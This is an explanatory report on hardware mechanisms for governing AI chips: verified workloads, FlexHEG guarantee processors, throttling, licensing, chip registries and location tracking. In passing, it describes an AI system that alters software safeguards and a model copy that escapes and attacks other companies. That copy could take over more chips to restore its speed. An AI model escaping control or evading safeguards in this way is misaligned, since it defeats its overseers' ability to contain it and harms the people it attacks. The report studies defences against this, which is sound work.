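An operator's traffic contains customers' conversations and trade secrets, and sometimes the model itself. Hashes protect this data in storage, but auditors need the original data to repeat the work. Shavit proposed doing this on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Cankaya prefers to do it inside the operator's own building, so that confidential data wouldn't leave even in encrypted form. The isolated cluster would need even stricter protection than the rest of the data centre, because it would include programmable machines made by the verifier, possibly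 a hostile government, and would process the operator's most valuable secrets.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Buterin suggested as a safeguard for his switch, might eventually make the isolated computers unnecessary. The verifier could use one to confirm, without receiving the model, that a committed model had produced a certain answer. The proofs are still very slow to produce. Cankaya's draft cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Processing the tokens without a proof takes well under a second.

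Proving only a random sample of requests greatly reduces the computing needed. According to the draft, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. In a fleet of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day, this would be enough to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.03% of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times as large might need ten times as much computing per proof. Existing proofs also use whole numbers and don't exactly reproduce an AI chip's rounding, so for now they confirm only an approximation of what the chip did.

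### Can any method single out the dangerous uses?

A critic of strict controls on AI chips, who had advised the US government on its chip export rules, made a more basic objection. Governments can control uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity, because in large quantities uranium has only two main uses, bombs and power stations. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so controlling them as strictly would intrude on many people. The critic had hoped to find a mechanism of the kind Shavit described and spent months looking for one. The critic concluded that no known technique could identify or prevent only the excessively dangerous uses while protecting privacy and freedom in nearly all the others, and that probably none existed. The critic still thought that some export controls and checks on customers were justified.

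The newer designs weaken this objection where the rule concerns the size of a training run. An inspector can look for a large run without reading anyone's conversations, and someone with a home computer would be unaffected. Inspectors would still need to do some monitoring of innocent data centre users to establish that their chips weren't training in secret. But a hash of a hospital's records, or a measurement of its power use, discloses far less than the records would.

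Recomputation could also enforce a list of approved models, since it can confirm which model produced an answer. This too could be done without revealing the answer to the verifier.

Neither method can show what somebody is using an approved model for. The same question about a virus might come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. Cankaya suggests having AI "inspector agents" read a sample of conversations inside the isolated computers and report only their verdicts. No official would read the text unless there was a problem, but a foreign government's software would, and its verdict could put an innocent customer under investigation.

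Such software would also make mistakes. If it examined 11,000 conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 11 false alarms a day from a single fleet. Commenters on the draft argued that a government intent on cheating could hide its violations among the false alarms until the other side stopped taking alarms seriously. Cankaya agrees that the two governments would need a procedure for telling malfunctions from cheating, but his draft doesn't provide one.

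The draft offers an answer to the critic's complaint that computing history has no meaningful precedent. For nuclear arms control, engineers have built machines that measure a warhead's radiation and give inspectors only a yes or a no, without revealing the warhead's design. The result answers a single question about physics that both sides agreed on beforehand. A limit on the number of operations in a training run could probably be checked in a similar way. It is much harder to see how two rival governments could agree in advance on a test for whether a stranger's conversation was dangerous.

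## Updatable rules and graduated slowdowns on the chip

A cap on training runs can go out of date while the chips that enforce it still have years of use left. Replacing the chips would be expensive, and stopping them all would shut down far more than is needed to address the danger. Researchers have proposed two designs between a fixed limit and a global stop. One would let several governments change the rules on chips already in use, and the other would slow a chip without turning it off.

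### A second processor beside the AI chip

The first design, Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), began as an idea of David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), and three more papers followed in 2025.

Each AI chip would share its sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler computer called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read, encrypt or block it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this arrangement an interlock. Its main advantage is that the guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own reports of its work.

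The drawback is the amount of data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the memory traffic would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own. Encrypting the links to neighbouring chips would take 3%, and encrypting the link to the rest of the server 0.5%.

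They therefore suggest adapting the network interface controller, which connects a server to the data centre's network. Many controllers already encrypt traffic, and a data centre can replace them without a redesign of the AI chip. Traffic between chips in the same server wouldn't pass through the controller, but the controller could read the chips' memory directly.

FlexHEG has to meet two requirements. An owner must have no feasible way to bypass the rules, even with physical possession of the chip, and the authorized parties must be able to install new rules without new hardware. These are hard to combine because an attacker can try any route used for legitimate updates. The 2024 report accepts a weaker version of the first requirement, in which bypassing the rules would cost too much per chip to be worthwhile. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably break into the best existing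 enclosures, but can't say how much this would cost per device.

### Counting operations across many chips

A single chip can't measure the size of the training run it is contributing to. FlexHEG therefore has each chip's guarantee processor attach a signed receipt to every result the chip sends to another chip, recording how many operations went into that result. The next guarantee processor adds its own chip's operations and passes on the new total.

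Suppose the rule limits a training run to 10^25 operations, and three clusters have each used 4 × 10^24 to produce part of a model. The developer can combine two of the parts, for a total of 8 × 10^24. Adding the third would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, so the guarantee processors would block that step. They would also have to count shared work only once, for instance if all three clusters had started from the same half-trained model.

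Workload attestation gives an outsider evidence to act on, but here the hardware enforces the rule itself, so no outsider needs a report. Petrie and colleagues suggest other rules that could use the same receipts, such as requiring a safety test at set points during training, or letting a powerful model run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place.

A developer might get around the limit by training several smaller models and sending each question to whichever one handled it best. Each model would have a modest total, and the guarantee processors might never detect that the models were part of one system. According to the 2024 report, such a system would probably be weaker than a single large model, so regulators could compensate by setting the limit lower.

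Like inspectors who recompute a model's answers, the guarantee processor can't detect what a user wants them for.

### How a rule changes

Suppose seven governments run the system and any five can change the rules. They decide to halve the limit on training runs, from 10^25 operations to 5 × 10^24. The 2024 report's update process would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers write the new limit into the guarantee processor's firmware and publish the source code, which chip owners can inspect and compile for themselves.
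2. Five or more governments sign the new firmware.
3. Owners install it, and each guarantee processor checks the signatures first.
4. The next periodic licence specifies the oldest firmware version still allowed. A chip with an older version stops working until its owner installs the update.

Without the last step, an owner who disliked the new limit could ignore it. The owner can still wait until the current licence runs out before complying. If licences last three months, as in the report's example, an owner who renewed just before the vote has almost three months left under the old rule. A run of 10^25 operations takes 10,000 chips about 29 days, so a developer could start one after the vote and finish it before the licence expires.

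The governments could shorten the interval, which is a setting they can update, but owners would then have to fetch licences more often. For data centres cut off from the internet, the report suggests a data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction. Licences could come in through it without secrets leaking out.

Compulsory licences also make a general stop possible again. If five of the seven governments must sign each licence, any three can halt every chip by refusing. In general, when k of n parties must sign, any n − k + 1 of them can block a renewal. Buterin's rule requires three out of three, so any one party can block a renewal.

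To limit this power, Petrie and colleagues would let a chip fall back on a permanent baseline rule. For example, the rule might allow any work on a small cluster as long as its outside connections stayed slow. The speed limit could be an average over several days, so an owner could load data quickly at the start of a job and remove the results at the end. The baseline might also allow larger clusters to run models that the authorities had approved as safe. A refusal to sign would then stop large training projects but leave many ordinary services running.

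### Agreements between rival governments

Governments could use FlexHEG solely to prove to one another how they had used their chips, and rely on diplomacy or sanctions if someone broke the rules. Petrie and colleagues also describe an option between this and compulsory rules, a binding commitment in which an owner voluntarily locks its chips into a rule for a fixed time. Two rivals could each do this on condition that the other did the same. If they promised to renew well before the commitments expired, one side's failure to renew would give the other some warning.

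The paper on international uses includes a simple model of when such agreements would last, which Petrie and colleagues summarise in their overview. It suggests that an agreement would be stable under three conditions:

- A country that cheated would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race, because the others would find out quickly.
- Both sides would put the risk of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 10% or more.
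- Neither side would value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

As a rough calculation, if keeping the agreement is worth 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, then cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the agreement. If faster detection cut the chance of winning from 75% to 50%, cheating would be worth about 0.68. But a government that thought the risk of catastrophe was negligible, or dreaded its rival's victory more than anything else, would use different numbers.

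Compulsory rules would make a sudden exit harder, because no country acting alone could remove them from its chips. A country with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making new chips without guarantee processors.

### Slowing a chip by starving it of data

FlexHEG's rules mostly allow an operation or block it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) seeks a response that can vary with the degree of suspicion. The paper considers an AI system with broad access to the computer it runs on, which might alter software safeguards but couldn't alter circuits. If the chip slowed down, the system would have to either work more slowly, which would give people time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model that needed less computing.

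Ma and colleagues restrict the flow of data inside the chip. An AI chip keeps numbers it will soon need in a cache, which is much faster than its main memory. The first of their four controls reduces the usable size of the cache, the second adds a delay to each request for data, and the third limits how often the cache can reply. The fourth restricts access to the small shared memories inside the chip's processing cores.

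Each control has several settings, down to an eighth of the normal capacity or speed, and can switch between them in one clock cycle. None needs more than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a tiny number for a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

Ma and colleagues tested the controls in a detailed software simulation of Nvidia's A100, using calculations from three language models. They separately tested two stages of inference, prefill, in which the model processes the user's whole request at once, and decode, in which it generates the answer one token at a time.

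| Control at its strongest setting | Speed lost in reading the request | Speed lost in writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache cut to an eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay made eight times as long | 3% | 80% |
| Cache replies cut to an eighth of the normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access cut to an eighth | 63% | 17% |

Each control mainly affects one stage, so slowing a whole service requires at least two controls. If a request normally spends half its time in each stage, the longer delay alone would make it take about three times as long. Shrinking the cache as well would make it take about five times as long as normal, if the two effects were independent.

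Most pairs of controls overlap, so the combined slowdown is smaller than their separate effects would suggest. A few pairs reinforce each other. For example, shrinking the cache forces the chip to use its main memory more, so slowing the main memory at the same time has a larger effect than it would alone.

Three of the controls take effect almost immediately. Shrinking the cache takes longest, about 80,000 clock cycles, because the chip doesn't erase data already stored in the disabled part. The paper converts this to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's speed of 1.41 billion cycles a second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds.

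Ma and colleagues also tried the controls on six ordinary programs for scientific computing, graphics and converting data between formats. All but one lost far less speed than the language models did, and the exception was a simulation that also relied heavily on shared memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. This is useful because the controls can favour non-AI work without identifying it. But six programs are a small test, and the controls don't separate dangerous AI from harmless AI, so they would slow a hospital's transcription model along with a model that was attacking a bank.

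Nobody has yet built the controls into a physical chip. Ma and colleagues expect the same pattern on newer designs, though the exact figures may change. They tested inference but not training, which might respond much as the reading stage does because it also processes many tokens at once.

Someone would still have to work out when a slowdown is needed. The order to slow down could be a signed message from a trusted authority. A hostile owner could block that message, though, so the chip might need to run slowly by default and reach full speed only with a valid licence.

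### One emergency, three responses

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips, in a run of 10^26 operations that takes 29 days. After 19 days, its staff discover that a test copy of the partly trained model has escaped and is attacking other companies from rented chips. Elsewhere, a hospital uses AI to transcribe consultations, and a weather service runs a six-hour forecast every night. All of them use chips with the necessary controls, and for now we assume that any response takes effect immediately.

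| | Full stop | 90% slowdown | Training-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run, with 10 days left | Stops | Needs 100 more days | Stops |
| Escaped copy | Stops | Works at a tenth of its speed | Keeps working at full speed |
| Transcription that takes one minute | Stops | Takes ten minutes | Continues as normal |
| Six-hour weather forecast | Stops | Takes 60 hours, too late to be useful | Continues as normal |
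| What the chip must know about the work | Nothing | Nothing | Whether it is training, which may depend on receipts from other chips |

The training-only rule does the least harm to everyone else, but it doesn't stop the attack, because the escaped copy is running a model, not training one. The governments would need a second rule to stop it, such as a list of approved models. If the developer was using reinforcement learning, the training-only rule would also have to block updates to the model while allowing the inference that produces its practice attempts, because blocking that inference would stop ordinary services too.

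The slowdown needs no such definitions, and the governments can easily reverse it if the alarm turns out to be false. But it leaves the attacker with some capacity, and an escaped copy that took over ten times as many chips would be back at its original speed. A 90% cut also exceeds the 80% that Ma and colleagues achieved with any one of their four controls, so it would require several controls together or a cruder method, such as letting the chip work for one second in every ten.

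Delays would change the comparison. With a weekly licence, a full stop could take up to seven days, but it would still interrupt the run, which has ten days left. If the governments first had to write the training-only rule and then wait for three-month licences to expire, the developer could finish training long before the rule took effect. The rule would therefore have to be on the chips already, with only a short wait to activate it. The slowdown could begin within a fraction of a second of a signed order, provided the order reached the chips.

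### The price of changing the rules later

A lock that only checks signatures can be small and permanent, but a guarantee processor has to do much more, including interpreting data traffic, counting operations across thousands of chips and installing updates. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to double-check one of the 192 processing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip. This takes more code, which means more places for mistakes. Because the guarantee processor has access to almost everything the AI chip does, someone who took control of it might steal the owner's models as well as escape the rules.

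The designers acknowledge this danger and propose using a simple, well-studied processor and publishing its design and code so that anyone can look for flaws. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen processors to confirm that they match the published design. Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and following the majority, so that one with a hidden backdoor couldn't decide alone. But each additional supplier is also another possible saboteur. Updates would let engineers fix flaws discovered after the chips were in use.

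The same updates could bring in harsher rules. A company that bought chips under a limit of 10^25 operations might find a few years later that the limit had dropped to 10^22, or that its chips would no longer work unless it reported every job to a regulator. If updates were compulsory, the company couldn't keep the rules it had accepted when it bought the chips.

The main protection against this is multi-party approval. If five of seven governments must sign an update, no government can impose a rule that serves only its own interests. But under the 2024 design, an update can also change who may vote and how many votes are needed, which weakens the protection. Five governments could remove the other two or lower the requirement to three.

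Dalrymple originally proposed a stronger protection, in which the first set of rules would restrict all later ones, for instance by forbidding any rule that made chips report to the authorities. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them. They would also have to get the bottom layer of firmware right the first time, because nobody could ever update it. Even then, the people with the power to set the rules might not agree to limit themselves.

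The baseline rule has a similar problem, because it protects owners only if nobody can revoke it. If it permanently allowed clusters of 1,000 chips and developers then learned to combine 100 such clusters over slow links, regulators would have no reliable way to close the loophole on chips already sold.

Petrie and colleagues concluded that using FlexHEG only for verification, without forced updates but perhaps with voluntary commitments, would probably best preserve the privacy Dalrymple wanted. An owner could then refuse a harsher rule, but other parties could tell which rules its chips were following. The hardware would no longer stop an owner who was willing to break the rules openly.

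## What each design takes to build and inspect

Before rival governments could rely on one of these designs, chipmakers would have to build it, and each side would need a way to check the other's chips. Most of the designs have not been built. Ansari reviewed the published proposals in April 2026 and found that nobody had manufactured Petrie's embedded off-switch or FlexHEG's guarantee processor, or tested either against a physical attack.

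### How ready each mechanism is

The review covered proposals published since 2022 and merged overlapping ones, leaving 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated them on a simplified version of the technology readiness scale, which runs from a bare idea at level 1 to a working product at level 9.

A "deployable" mechanism already works as a prototype or product (levels 7 to 9). A "near-term" one needs engineering but no new science (levels 4 to 6). One that "needs research" is plausible but has no working prototype (levels 2 and 3), and a "speculative" one is one that there is no clear way to build (level 1). Many mechanisms have two ratings because they come in an easier and a harder version.

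| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable |
| Refusal of cloud service to particular customers | Deployable |
| Physical inspection | Deployable |
| Export controls | Deployable |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for finding large computing sites; near-term for picking out AI |
| Software that classifies workloads | Deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if the operator tries to evade it |
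| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Deployable for monitoring and equipment sales; near-term for full control of production |
| Licences for large training runs | Deployable as a legal duty to report; needs research if hardware enforces them |
| Chip registry | Near-term, though analysis of trade data is deployable |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Location tracking | Near-term in software; needs research if it must resist tampering |
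| Remote checks of a chip's licence | Near-term with existing security features; needs research if it must resist governments |
| Limits on networking | Near-term with equipment outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Metering of operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Workload attestation by the chip | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Needs research |
| FlexHEG's verifiable claims | Needs research |
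| Embedded off-switches | Needs research |
| Remote disablement | Needs research technically; speculative politically |
| Control shared among several signatories | Speculative |

These ratings are Ansari's own reading of the literature, not a survey of engineers. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Secret work by companies or governments may be further ahead than the published literature shows. Parts of the review are also out of date. It found no published measurements of how often power monitoring raises false alarms, but Kimpson's experiments now provide some for one chip and for a simulated data centre.

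A global switch needs an off-switch and shared control. Shared control has the lower rating, mostly for institutional reasons. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how they would protect their keys, or what should happen if one didn't respond, although in Buterin's design the chips would stop. Checking three signatures is hardly more difficult than checking one, so the low rating probably shouldn't count against the circuit.

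The Fixed Set's limits on networking inside the chip are also speculative, although they sound more modest than a worldwide off-switch. Slower network equipment outside the chip is much closer to use, but Ansari found no analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training and still allow legitimate supercomputing. The proposed cap of 125 kilobytes a second was designed to let text through, and a climate model running on thousands of chips would probably need far more.

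A chipmaker could meter operations by adapting existing counters, scattering Petrie's small blocks across the chip, or adding a guarantee processor. Existing counters are the cheapest and the easiest to defeat. Ansari suggests using them for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and keeping guarantee processors for international agreements. RAND's 2024 hardware report similarly warns that the H100's existing security features, which Nvidia built so that cloud customers could safely share machines, don't protect the chip's operation from someone who can physically attack it.

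Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for one of Petrie's blocks once designers add protection against attackers who measure a circuit's power use to work out its secrets, or who briefly disturb its voltage to make it accept a bad licence. Measuring power use matters less for a block that holds only a public key, but disturbing the voltage remains a danger. Even if the protections doubled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 1% of an H100's transistors.

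The mechanisms best suited to a treaty are mostly the least ready, with physical inspection the main exception. Ansari considers on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches strong fits for a treaty, but all four need research.

### From a finished design to most of the world's chips

Ansari uses CNAS's estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun in April 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and early 2034. The review projects that chipmaking will remain concentrated in a few companies until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Governments that started now might therefore finish in time, but only if there were few delays.

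We can use a simple calculation to check the four years allowed for the chips to spread. Suppose the world's total AI computing power multiplies by *g* each year, every new chip has a lock, and nobody retires an old one. The unlocked chips' computing power stays constant while the total grows, so after *t* years their share is *g*^−*t*. That share falls to a tenth when *g*^*t* equals 10, which takes log 10 ÷ log *g* years.

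Epoch AI's older estimate of *g*, for Nvidia's chips since 2019, is 2.3. At that rate, unlocked chips would fall to 10% of the total after about 2.8 years. The latest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is 2.5, which shortens the time to about 2.5 years.

But the newer figure describes the chips sold each quarter, and the total stock has been growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If sales then multiply by 2.5 each year, the stock will multiply by about 2.7 in 2026 and 2.6 in 2027, and its annual growth factor will keep approaching 2.5.

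Buterin's target of a 90–99% cut requires the unlocked share to fall to between 10% and 1%.

| Growth of total computing power each year | Years until a 90% cut is possible | Years until a 99% cut is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.3 times | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |

CNAS's four years look reasonable on these figures. At 2.5 times a year, unlocked chips would make up 2.6% of the total by then.

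The wait would be longer if chip production grew more slowly. Epoch AI expected spending on AI data centres and equipment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 but saw no guarantee that it would keep growing rapidly afterwards. A treaty could also lengthen the wait, because Al Ramiah and colleagues want production quotas as well as licences, and making fewer new chips would keep the old ones in the majority for longer.

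A falling percentage of unlocked chips can also make the remaining danger look smaller than it is. If a mandate had taken effect at the end of 2025, chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s would have had no lock. Two and a half years later, those chips would be only a tenth of the total, but at 40% utilization they could still perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours, if anyone could link them all. Each year of delay in introducing locked chips multiplies the unlocked stock by about 2.5, so two years of design work would increase it to around 125 million H100 equivalents.

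The calculation would also fail if some factories stayed outside the scheme. If a tenth of new computing power came without locks, the unlocked share would never fall to 10%. China already makes its own AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, so the Huawei site has the capacity of about 105,000, enough for 10^26 operations in four weeks.

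A mandate might increase production of chips it doesn't cover. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, critics feared that foreign buyers would turn from tracked American chips to Huawei's. Chips that governments other than their own can switch off would give those buyers a stronger reason to do so.

Owners retire old chips, which would speed up the replacement, but they might keep unlocked ones running longer if they expected a pause. Petrie's firmware update could lock some existing chips without replacing them, though less securely. Governments that didn't want to wait would have to monitor the remaining chips from outside.

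### Counting chips and testing locks

Governments can inspect a global switch without knowing what anyone is computing. They need to know how many chips exist and where they are, and they need evidence that each chip has a working lock with the agreed keys.

A registry could follow each chip by serial number from factory to disposal. Ansari thinks this is practical because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023. Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

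The rest is harder to find. By September 2026, Epoch AI's public database of data centres covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, at 86 sites. Governments could find more by demanding sales and ownership records, but smugglers would still falsify theirs. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If each chip cost $40,000 including its share of the server, the gap would represent 80,000 chips. Omitting them would barely change a count of the world's chips, but they would be enough for a large cluster.

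Once inspectors have a list of chips, they can test a random sample. If 1% of the chips have altered locks, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. Testing 300 chips therefore gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, whether the list contains 100,000 chips or 100 million.

However, if the list contained 20 million H100s, 1% would be 200,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Finding smaller numbers of chips takes more checks.

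| Altered chips among 20 million | Share | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 60,000 |

The middle row matters most for Petrie's design, which aims to prevent anyone from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. An inspector who tested five chips a day for 240 days a year would test 1,200, so five inspectors could complete that row's 6,000 checks in a year. Completing the checks in the bottom row in the same time would take 50 inspectors.

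These calculations assume that inspectors choose from the whole list. If a government had altered every chip at one of 100 equally large sites, and inspectors took all 300 samples from a single site, they would have only a 1% chance of choosing the altered site. If the test recognised only half of the altered chips, inspectors would need about 600 checks instead of 300. Sampling from the list also cannot detect chips that are missing from it.

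The simplest test of a global switch is to withhold the next permission from a chip and see whether it stops. This would expose an owner who had disabled the lock, but not a manufacturer who had hidden a command that bypassed it. Ansari considers the hidden command the more serious threat from governments. Even a well-equipped laboratory would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, while a backdoor added during design, manufacture or packaging would reach a whole production run.

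Sampling is little help against such a backdoor. Every chip in the batch would contain it, so examiners would need only one, but they would have to recognise a few suspicious circuits among tens of billions of transistors, and would probably have to destroy the chip to look. Ansari describes an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests, short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring, but its developers don't think that level is feasible yet.

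Granular limits that depend on what a chip is doing also need continuing evidence. A lock that was sound in January is probably still sound in February if its seal is unbroken. But a data centre that served customers in January could spend February training a model, so its records or sensors have to cover both months. Inspectors can save work by checking a random sample of the records, as Shavit and Cankaya propose, but the records themselves can't have gaps.

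Other granular limits fall between these cases. Inspectors can check a Fixed Set pod mainly as hardware, although they also have to look for hidden cables and for pods that cooperate over slow links. With individual licences, the meter in the chip enforces the allowance, so inspectors don't have to follow every job. The regulator still needs to know who holds each chip, and probably what it is for, to decide whether to renew its licence.

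### Checks on the chip and checks around it

A lock built into a chip works even if nobody knows where the chip is. Inspectors can install network taps and power meters only in a building they know about, and only if its owner lets them.

Taps have the great advantage of working on chips already in use, so governments could monitor the unlocked chips of 2025 without waiting years for locked ones to outnumber them. Each country could also build its own taps, which it would trust more than a circuit its rival designed. If engineers found a flaw in a tap, they could replace the tap and keep the chips.

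The drawback of taps is that they need paid guards and inspectors for as long as the agreement lasts. Ansari notes that physical inspection faces no technological obstacle but takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Taps and meters at the edge of a building also miss much of what its chips are doing. Designers can add sensors nearer the chips, but each one gives a foreign inspector closer access to business secrets.

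A global switch needs both a circuit in each chip and outside inspection, because only the circuit can make the chip stop by itself, and only an outsider can confirm that the circuit is there. A limit on use could be verified entirely with outside equipment if the governments were willing to enforce the limit by other means.

### Bringing the chips together

One treaty draft avoids the replacement problem by gathering AI chips at monitored sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely. It would limit training and have inspectors track the chips and verify their use.

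Governments could bring old and new chips under supervision at the same time, without waiting for a new circuit. But they would have to move or supervise millions of chips, including those held in small groups at universities and hospitals. The important figure would then be the share of chips they missed.

Monitored sites are also weaker than locks if the agreement collapses. A government could expel the inspectors and keep using every chip at full speed. Locked chips would stop when their permission ran out, unless the government had found a way to unlock them.

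Inspectors at the sites would still need a rule they could check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that an ideal agreement might allow a project only if its developers had made a convincing case that it was safe. Because researchers can't yet define such a case well enough, the paper uses limits on training compute as a substitute. It also treats finding the chips as a separate task.

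Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, gives figures for such a system. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, the later equipment would cost $1–10 billion a year.

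The estimated cost of Plan A looks affordable, but the estimate comes from people who want the plan adopted, and much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, puts development at one to two years, close to the most optimistic estimate the UN Scientific Advisory Board collected.

Plan A would leave inspectors at training sites with fewer secrets to protect. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, data centres used for frontier training would have to publish their activity, including their training methods, while those that serve customers would remain private. But persuading companies and armed forces to publish that research might be harder than building equipment to check it confidentially.

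Even if governments tracked down 98.5% of existing chips, as the AI Futures Project expects, many would still be missing. At the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% would have equaled 300,000 H100s. If the total stock of chips grew 2.5-fold each year until the end of 2028, just before the agreement in the scenario, the missing 1.5% would equal about 4.7 million H100s, three times the capacity of Colossus 2.

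Kokotajlo answers that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects. This is persuasive for Plan A, in which the open projects continue to advance. It is much less reassuring under MIRI's halt or a global switch, because a secret project could overtake the others while they were stopped. A complete stop therefore needs a more accurate chip count than a slowdown does.

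### Knowing where a chip is

Of these ideas, location tracking has come closest to wide use. In the best-known method, a server at a known location sends a chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be.

Suppose a company has declared that its chips are in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply from one of them after 4 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, a message could travel at most 600 kilometres each way in that time, so the chip must be within that distance. It can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometres from the server, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since a congested network can delay a message from a nearby chip.

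Passing the messages on to a chip in China would only add to the delay. An owner who extracted the chip's key could cheat by keeping a small computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. An owner could also disconnect the chip. Inspectors would then know only that it had stopped replying, though they would probably investigate if 10,000 chips stopped at once.

The cost is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips. Ansari cites an estimate of under $1 million over several years for a software system with several dozen servers. Transformer reported a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, which thought 100 to 500 servers might be needed. At about $25,000 per server a year, that would come to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so governments might not have to install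 their own.

Nvidia already sells software that helps data centres track their chips. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, lets customers monitor chips at different sites and can report which country they are in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use it, so that the US Commerce Department could audit their chips' identity and location. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery. Even if each chip were three times as fast as an H100, 100,000 would amount to only 1.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

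The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips. It was still not law on 4 December 2026, although Eastland reported that the last Senate committee chairman whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill.

Companies could comply with the act through timing signals, site inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Timing signals would be the hardest of the three to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they would also be the cheapest.

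In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He added that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

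The timetable depends on how much of the technology is already in the chips. The act as introduced allowed 180 days, but a major change to a chip's design usually takes two or three years. Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents showed its processors already contained the necessary key. If so, a firmware update might be enough, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought the work could take as little as six months.

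Locating a chip does not disable it, so if an auditor found that a shipment had gone to China, the chips would keep working there while officials decided what to do. A chip's location also does not identify its user, since a Chinese company can rent computing time on chips in Malaysia.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would move US law from tracking chips towards the individual licences that CNAS and RAND proposed in 2024. A related idea, region locking, would disable a chip that couldn't prove it was in a permitted country.

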